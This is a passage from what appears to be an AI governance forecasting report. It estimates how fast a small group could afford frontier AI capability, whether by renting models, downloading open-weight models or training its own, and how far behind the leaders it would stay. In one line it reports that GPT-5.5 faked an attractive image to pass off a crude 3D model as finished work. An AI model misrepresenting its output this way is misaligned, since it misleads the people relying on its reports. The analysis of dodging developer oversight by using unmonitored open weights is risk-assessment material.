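|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | April 2023 to March 2025 | Per token | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Per benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Per benchmark score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* | Year to August 2026 | Per task | About 30-fold |

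A price per token can be misleading when models use very different numbers of tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and got the same score. At equal prices per token, Fable's answers would cost nearly three times as much.

The choice of score matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold for the worst-scoring group. A study that concentrates on recent, high scores will therefore report a much faster fall than one that includes older scores.

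### Subsidies and the cost of finished work

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. A steady subsidy wouldn't affect the trend, because a company that always charges half its costs lowers its prices as fast as its costs fall. A growing subsidy would make prices fall faster than costs. If companies went from charging twice their costs to charging half of them over two years, this alone would halve prices each year, and a 13-fold annual fall in price would reflect only a 6.5-fold fall in cost. The open-weight results make it unlikely that subsidies explain the whole fall in price, although the companies hosting those models could be selling at a loss too.

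Another reader, Mira, pointed out that a benchmark price leaves out failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who checks the result. Suppose a job costs $10 in model fees and $50 for a person to check. If the model fee falls 13-fold, the total drops only 15%, from $60 to about $51.

There is good evidence that the checking is still necessary. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design job in which GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model with an attractive picture that it had faked with an image generator. A client would have had to open the 3D model to notice. The Center built an automated judge to do this kind of checking, but concluded that people were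 still needed.

This objection is weaker for work that is easy to check. A group trying to break into a computer, for example, can tell at once whether it has succeeded.

### Renting a capability

Even with these corrections, using a frontier model costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train one. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newsletter Latent Space measured it writing 33 tokens a second at up to $50 per million tokens, or just under $6 an hour. The $5 million team has $2 million left after paying its staff, enough to run 38 agents at that rate day and night for a year. Large jobs can use up the money faster because they run many agents at once; Latent Space often ran 20 to 50. The $6 covers only what the model writes, so having it read long documents would cost more.

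So the team can use a frontier capability now, at least two years before it could afford to train an equivalent model. But the team depends on a company that can see its requests, refuse them or close its account. Companies are also most likely to block the capabilities that a dangerous group would want.

### Downloading and adapting one

An open-weight model removes that dependence, because its developer can't monitor private copies or take them back. In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind closed models on average, according to Epoch AI.

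Some capable models run on a gaming computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach models that run on a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. It first calculated that the card's memory could hold a model of at most about 40 billion parameters, with each parameter compressed to about half a byte and some memory set aside for the text in use. It then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models up to that size and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the lines.

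| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with only 32 billion parameters, scored 74% seven months later. But small open models took almost twice as long to catch up with the frontier on LM Arena as on exams such as this. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use longer than the lag on exams. The same tuning could exaggerate the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

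The memory calculation also understates what reasoning models need, because it allows for about 8,000 tokens of text and they can average 20,000. With that much text, only about 25 billion parameters would fit in memory, and EXAONE 4.0 would be too big. However, developers can reduce this memory use, and small models have kept improving. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that by May 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, which takes up 15 gigabytes, nearly matched a model with 284 billion parameters on the Artificial Analysis index.

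The largest open-weight models need much more than a gaming card. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they would fill the memory of nearly 50 RTX 5090s. They would also fit on 24 H100s. Renting those at the late-2026 price would cost about $66 an hour, or $580,000 for a year, which the $5 million team could easily afford.

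Epoch AI concludes in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This holds only while developers keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, a group that wanted a private copy would have to steal one or train its own, and the training forecast would matter much more.

A group can also adapt a downloaded model by training it a little further on examples of the intended work. Adapting a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which would cost roughly $34 at the late-2026 price. Preparing good examples would probably cost far more than the computing.

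Distillation can improve a model's performance substantially. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek distilled its much larger R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, and the resulting model scored 62%. A small team can also use distillation if it has access to a stronger model's outputs.

### The limits of using other people's models

Renting or downloading a model gives a group only what other customers can get, and the developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Adapting the model could still put the group ahead in a narrow field where it has unusual data or expertise, but that wouldn't give it the most capable general system.

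Spending more on use doesn't remove this limit. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of computation at the time of use. Using the best models is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest records took larger models and longer reasoning.

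The leaders can afford far more of this than a small group can. According to Epoch AI, by October 2026 OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

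## Projecting what the leaders will spend

The leaders' budgets don't affect when a small group can afford today's frontier training, but they do affect how far behind the group will be by then. The forecast therefore also needs g, the factor by which the leaders' spending on a single frontier run rises each year. If a dollar also buys h times as much computation each year, the number of operations in the run grows by a factor of g × h each year.

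### The record up to 2025

Forecasts usually start from Epoch AI's estimate that training cost has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, which describes past growth. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, the period forecasters most need. With an h of 1.49, that growth in compute implies a g between 2.7 and 3.4.

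Some of this growth comes from runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, which will stop once they reach the nine-month limit. A g of 3.5 would then fall to 2.5.

The cost of the clusters themselves rose more slowly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year. Cost grew faster, at 3.3-fold a year, between the two expensive machines that Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* compares: Frontier, a $200 million machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2022, and xAI's Colossus, which used more than $7 billion of hardware in 2025. But Frontier is a government machine for general scientific work, so the comparison partly reflects companies entering a field where public laboratories used to lead.

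### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's estimates. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 bill. OpenAI has also disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

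Individual sites are growing almost as fast. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This estimate rests on ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips.

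The big technology companies that build most of these sites are increasing their capital spending (what they pay for buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that they would spend nearly $700 billion that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

| What is growing | Computation, yearly growth | Dollars, yearly growth |
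|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs (history) | 4 to 5 | 3.5 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (history) | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's total computing | | 4 |
| OpenAI's total computing | 4 | 3 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 | about 2.2 |
| AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 | about 1.7 |
| Big technology companies' capital spending | | 1.7 |

The dollar figures for the largest data centre and for chips sold come from dividing the growth in computation by 1.49.

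### Why total spending is a poor guide to one run

None of the 2026 figures measures g directly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) breaks down Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year. Less than a third went to serving customers, and most went to research and development. If research took $6 billion and Anthropic put a tenth of that into final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, the final runs for all the models Anthropic trained in those six months would have cost about $600 million. That is enough for three runs of 10^26 operations at the late-2026 price.

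The tenth could also change. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and compute means research computing. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.5. Doubling the compute as well raises that to 2. A company whose researchers get more help from AI therefore has a good reason to buy more computing for experiments, even if it never trains a larger model.

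Higher prices can also raise spending without buying any more computation. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 include $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its total for the quarter. The company said this costs "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

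Capital spending is an even looser guide. Some of it pays for capacity that won't open for years, and much of the rest pays for computers that serve cloud customers or recommend videos and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Even the size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, because a company can divide one site among many jobs or, less commonly, link several sites for a single job.

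### Whether cheaper training makes leaders spend less

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched comparable models with about a tenth of the training compute, and many commentators expected AI companies to cut their spending on chips. Such cuts could bring g below 1 as algorithms improved. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise instead.

A popular version of this argument, repeated by Axios, relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI considers the analogy weak. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but more efficient cars have mostly just reduced fuel bills, so we can't use the paradox to predict whether more efficient AI will increase total consumption.

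The better tool is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. Let p be the price of AI relative to other goods and ε the elasticity, assumed constant. The quantity of AI that people buy, relative to other goods, is proportional to p^(−ε). Multiplying by the price gives relative spending:

spending on AI ÷ spending on other goods ∝ p^(1 − ε).

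If ε is 1.5, AI is what economists call a gross substitute for other goods, and a tenfold fall in price raises this ratio about threefold. If ε is 0.5, AI is a gross complement, and the same price drop cuts the ratio to about a third.

Epoch AI expects AI to be a gross substitute for two reasons. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, through the performance effect, and cheaper AI can replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labour. During the deep learning era, spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But efficiency may not have caused the increase, since investors might have put in the money anyway once the products became useful.

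The history of ordinary computing shows how the argument could fail. The economist William Nordhaus found that the price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, as expected for a gross substitute. The share then fell to about 0.6% by early 2025, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second phone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time.

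AI would follow the same path if it remained mainly a chatbot that nearly everybody already had. If it can do most human work, it has far more room to grow, because wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much work AI will be able to take over. Falling revenue, idle chips and lower rents while AI prices fell would be good evidence against Epoch AI's position.

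There was little sign of saturation in 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but one slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation when the company was still paying extra for scarce chips.

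Even if Epoch AI is right about total spending, g doesn't have to be large. A company could put all its savings from training into experiments and serving more customers. The type of improvement also matters. Distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper, so it gives the leaders less reason to do larger training runs than an improvement that also works at the largest scale.

### Money, power and chips

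So far, lenders have been willing to finance growth. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt carries 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is repaid last, carries 8.5%.

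Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop growth in the near term. That seems right for the next year or two, but these loans depend on the boom continuing. Broadcom and Google support the debt because they expect to sell more equipment, and a fall in demand would hurt them at the same time as Anthropic. Anthropic's total commitments have reached about $895 billion, according to Rijo, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The large technology companies also have less spare cash than before. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

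Power and construction set a slower pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. The record would grow only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion.

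Chip output limits how long the leaders can grow faster than the rest of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

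Keeping up fourfold growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take spending to $8 trillion by 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If spending levelled off instead, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and the chips would keep improving.

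These limits apply to all of a company's computing, so a single run can grow for some time within them. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. In 100 days it could perform 3.8 × 10^27, at a cost of about $7 billion at the late-2026 rental price. A leader with access to the whole site could make its runs 38 times larger without building anything new, but it could not use those chips for anything else during a run.

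### A frontier that advances on modest runs

The leaders have not always used this freedom. If the largest runs reached 10^26 operations in 2025 and kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2026 would take 5 × 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than a fifth of that, though the largest may still have followed the trend. For the others, g may have been close to 1, even though Anthropic's total spending on computing roughly quadrupled that year.

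A likely reason is that research was a better use of the money. Chips were also scarce, and a smaller model needs fewer of them to serve each customer. A leader's large research budget buys better methods, so the frontier can move quickly while g stays low. A forecaster who measures the leaders' advantage only by the size of their runs could underestimate it, at least while the leaders keep those methods secret.

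The low value of g, 1, means that the dollar cost of a run stays constant. The central value, 2.5, is the historical growth rate excluding the part that came from longer runs, and it is close to the growth in the largest data centre. The high value, 3.5, is the full historical rate. The table applies each value to a frontier run that costs $190 million in late 2026, the same price a small group would pay.

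| Years after late 2026 | g = 1 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $190 million | $475 million | $665 million |
| 3 | $190 million | $3.0 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 5 | $190 million | $19 billion | $100 billion |

The spending in the central column looks affordable. If h stays at 1.49, the $3 billion run of late 2029 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, which Hyperion could finish in 40 days. The five-year figure in the high column is much harder to believe, because it is twice OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026 and would need about 11 sites the size of Hyperion for nine months. A g of 1 is unlikely to last five years unless the leaders agree to hold back, because $190 million is only about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

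## Calculating how far behind a small group stays

A small group's lag is how long ago the leaders reached the level the group has just reached. It depends on the same rates as the waiting time, and also on how fast the leaders' spending grows.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with an imaginary "Capability X". A large investor reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then, the investor has moved well past it. The example shows the order in which they reach the capability but not when, because it doesn't include growth rates.

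### Deriving the lag

With S, B and e as in the waiting-time formula, after t years the group can train a model that would cost B × e^t dollars today. The leaders' spending also grows by a factor of g a year, so their best model would cost S × (g × e)^t at today's prices. The lag L is how far back the leaders' best model was only as good as the group's is now:

S × (g × e)^(t − L) = B × e^t.

Taking logarithms gives

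L = [ln(S ÷ B) + t × ln(g)] ÷ ln(g × e).

If the group's budget also grows by a factor of g each year, the term with t drops out, and the lag stays constant at

L = ln(S ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × e).

In the original running example, S is $140 million, B is $5 million and h is 1.4. With g = 2.5 and a = 3, the team is 1.4 years behind today, and the lag grows by 0.39 years each year. With a = 6, the lag starts at 1.1 years and grows by 0.30 years each year. Faster progress shortens the lag because the 28-fold difference in spending then corresponds to fewer months of progress.

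The next table gives the lag in years at the late-2026 price of $190 million, with h = 1.49 and a = 4.

| Years after late 2026 | g = 1 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

All three columns show two years in the middle row because that is when the team reaches the frontier of late 2026, however far the leaders have advanced since. In the first row, faster growth in spending gives a shorter lag because the formula measures how long ago the leaders were at the team's level, and leaders who raised their spending quickly were there more recently. That row therefore depends on the assumption that g had the same value before 2026. The middle column fits the costs cited by Pilz and colleagues fairly well: $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, or growth of 2.8-fold a year.

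Under this formula, a rule such as "small groups have last year's frontier" is exactly right only when S ÷ B equals g × e, which is about 15 with the central values. Today, that means a group with $13 million for its final run. To stay one year behind, the group would need $32 million next year and $80 million the year after. The $5 million team is 1.7 years behind if it has to pay its staff first, and 2.2 years behind if it also pays for experiments at MiniMax's ratio. A hobbyist with $1,000 is four and a half years behind.

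With a fixed budget, the team moves along the leaders' path at a constant fraction of their speed, ln(e) ÷ ln(g × e), or about 66% with the central values. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) get 55% in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* because they assume slower algorithmic progress and faster growth in spending. With their figures, the lag grows by 0.45 years each year. They use the same algebra, so their result supports the arithmetic here but not the growth rates.

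### What secrecy adds

The formula so far assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms at the same time. That was roughly true when OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 publication on GPT-4 contained almost none of this, and that by then advances were reaching outsiders mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs.

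Developers still guard this information closely. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Suppose the leaders' algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and the group's by only a′. The lag becomes

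L = [ln(S ÷ B) + t × ln(g × a ÷ a′)] ÷ ln(g × e),

where e is the leaders' rate. Secrecy therefore widens the lag in the same way as faster growth in the leaders' spending. If a is 4 and a′ is 2, the lag grows as though the team had the leaders' algorithms but was falling behind their spending fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

Temporary secrecy adds much less to the team's lag. If every advance reaches the team d years late, the lag rises by d × ln(a) ÷ ln(g × e) and then grows at its usual rate. A one-year delay adds only about six months, because the team still benefits from better chips in the meantime.

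| What the $5 million team gets | Lag in late 2026 | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every advance at once | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Every advance, one year late | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Slower progress (a′ = 2) | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| No new advances (a′ = 1) | 1.3 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Advances that save more computation in large runs have a similar effect even when everyone knows about them. If a is 6 for the leaders and 4 for the team, the lag after five years is 3.3 years. (An important discovery by the small group would work in the other direction.)

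Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much private techniques matter in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the MMLU-Pro exam scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or very roughly threefold a year.

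Every major developer also got more out of its computation than small developers did. The advantage ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft. In the lag formula, a fixed advantage of 2.3-fold adds about four months, and one of 60-fold adds a year and a half. But Mertens and colleagues count the help of larger "teacher" models as part of a company's technique, so some of the advantage may come from the computation used for those larger models. After accounting for developer and date, efficiency still varied 41-fold between models at the top and bottom of the range, so a single figure for each company seems rather crude.

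At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute. Secrecy was therefore probably a small part of the leaders' advantage up to early 2025. It may be a larger part now, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with training runs below 10^26 operations.

### The case that cheap models catch up

A growing lag doesn't have to mean a growing difference in ability. A team could fall ten years behind the leaders and still be almost as capable, if those ten years brought little improvement. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that language models are heading towards something like this. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

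The argument starts from a version of the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective compute. The 1.7 stands for the part of text that no model can predict. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the remaining loss, so the improvement gets smaller every time.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who both start with a $1,000 run of 10^20 operations. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both of them. The meek developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. With e = 3.92 and g = 3.57, the difference in their losses after t years is

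gap = 0.85 × [e^(−0.155t) − (g × e)^(−0.155t)].

At first the leader pulls away. But the leader soon has little loss left to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty, and the gap begins to close. It peaks at

t = ln[ln(g × e) ÷ ln(e)] ÷ [0.155 × ln(g)],

or about 3.3 years. The table adds the lag from the earlier formula, with both developers starting level.

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Gap in loss | Lag |
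|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The last row is unrealistic, because the leader would be spending $110 trillion on one run, roughly the world's annual economic output. That doesn't weaken the argument much, since a leader who spent less would have an even smaller advantage. Gundlach and colleagues also modeled spending that stops growing after five years, and the gap hardly changed.

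The date of the peak is less certain. A budget of $1,000 was at the frontier in 2017, so the peak for that budget has already passed. For the amount spent on GPT-2, the model predicts a peak in the early to mid-2020s. With the older scaling law from 2020, whose exponent is 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues then ask whether the gap in loss matters in practice. They fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on the MMLU exam, and find that the two developers' scores start close together, separate, and meet again. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps an advantage longer.

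They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The judge would need about 2.65 ÷ gap tokens, which is 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 220 after 20 years. Human readers would need much more, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so the two models would still differ after 20 years.

There is little data on actual models. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a substitute. They found that the gap on MMLU-Pro was constant or perhaps growing, but they call this result inconclusive. The gap closed quickly when they compared the best models overall with those that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use. Large companies train many of those cheap models, so this comparison is better evidence about what customers can buy than about what small developers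 can train.

### Small differences in loss

The main weakness of the argument, as Gundlach and colleagues concede, is that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Their example is elementary arithmetic, which makes up very little text but requires a model to learn the rules. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and the probability it gives to these answers rises from 10% to 99%, its average loss falls by only 0.0002.

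In OpenAI's figures, a difference of a few hundredths in loss can accompany a large change in capability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses come from OpenAI's code, so they aren't on the same scale as the table above, but they suggest that a gap of 0.09 isn't negligible.

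How much such a fall matters depends partly on the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports Pachocki's point that very small falls near this floor could bring very large gains. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's text were 0.60, but only a sixth if it were zero.

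The meek-models calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which separated o3 from GPT-4o by 22 index points at almost the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data, because these models can go beyond imitating human text.

Returns also did not diminish in 2026 the way the calculation implied they would. With constant growth rates, loss should fall by less each year, but OpenAI's fell about seven times faster after February. 机器之心 reports a sharp drop in loss for Anthropic's unreleased November model too. A METR employee quoted by thezvi attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computation. Those methods will also help meek models unless they stay secret, in which case the lag will grow faster.

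Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the meek-models paper, have since narrowed the claim. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between a leader and a fixed-budget developer eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than ln(ln(C)), provided its growth is reasonably regular. ln(ln(C)) itself grows so slowly that going from 10^26 to 10^52 operations raises it by only 0.7.

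Exam scores stop at 100% but task length has no limit, so exam scores can understate the gap between models. Suppose a task takes n steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. A model that fails 1% of steps can manage about 70 of them, and one that fails 0.1% can manage about 700. Their single-step scores of 99% and 99.9% suggest convergence, but the second model can do tasks ten times as long.

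The running example shows how differently these measures can behave. The loss figures are calculated from the scaling law above, assuming that all training is pretraining. The task lengths come from Ho and colleagues' fits, in which a tenfold increase in computation adds 0.39 units of capability and each additional unit multiplies task length by 40.

| Leaders compared with the $5 million team | Late 2026 | Late 2031 |
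|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | 38 times | 3,700 times |
| Lag | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| Difference in loss | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Length of task completed half the time | 10 times | 160 times |

The upward trend in the last row is more reliable than the size of its figures. If failures per step fell only as fast as the avoidable part of the loss, halving them would take about 90 times as much computation, and the leaders' tasks would be 1.8 times as long as the small group's now and 3.6 times as long in 2031. In both calculations, the difference in loss shrinks while the difference in task length grows.

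Whether the team is catching up depends on what the user wants from the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so beyond a certain point a better model adds almost nothing. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will always get more from the leaders' model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly compares loss to reaction time, which tracks human intelligence, although equal changes in reaction time don't correspond to equal changes in intelligence.

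Any cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program gains nothing against human players, but it can still beat the phone. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders with even slightly better models to keep an advantage wherever the reward comes from beating an opponent, as in financial trading and in court.

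## Checking the calculated lag against released models

The lag formula puts the $5 million team 1.3 years, or about 16 months, behind the leaders in late 2026. Open-weight models offer a way to check this, because anyone can test them and compare the results with those of older closed models. Most studies put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the frontier, a much shorter lag than the formula gives.

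### How long open-weight models take to catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights were released with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

| Model | Parameters public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
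| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

An open model's lag is shortest on its release day and then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

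Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. They judged significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, since the closed model could score higher in the other 95%. The average lag was four months, but it would be six if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

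The two methods also start counting from different dates. Suppose a closed model leads for three months before a better one replaces it, and an open model later matches the first closed model. Raschka counts from the day the first closed model came out, while Epoch AI counts from the day its replacement did, so Epoch AI's lag is three months shorter. Raschka's definition is closer to the formula's, which measures how long ago the leaders reached the group's level.

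It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of benchmarks can answer this, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each. In every era, a leading company moves ahead with a new idea, and others work out how it was done and catch up. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model roughly halved from each era to the next.

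This measures how fast followers copy a breakthrough. By the time they do, the leaders have usually improved on their first model, so the gap to the current frontier doesn't have to shrink. Three eras also give only two halvings, which is very little data for a trend.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how badly a trend like this can mislead. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which reached zero on that date. On the day, the best open model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Dborin hadn't trusted the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. The main exception was coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, it rose moderately.

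Epoch AI's figures also suggest a fairly steady lag, of three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. The formula gives a steady lag when a follower's spending grows as fast as the leaders'. DeepSeek's training runs, for example, roughly tripled between December 2024 and April 2026, from 3.3 × 10^24 operations to 9.7 × 10^24.

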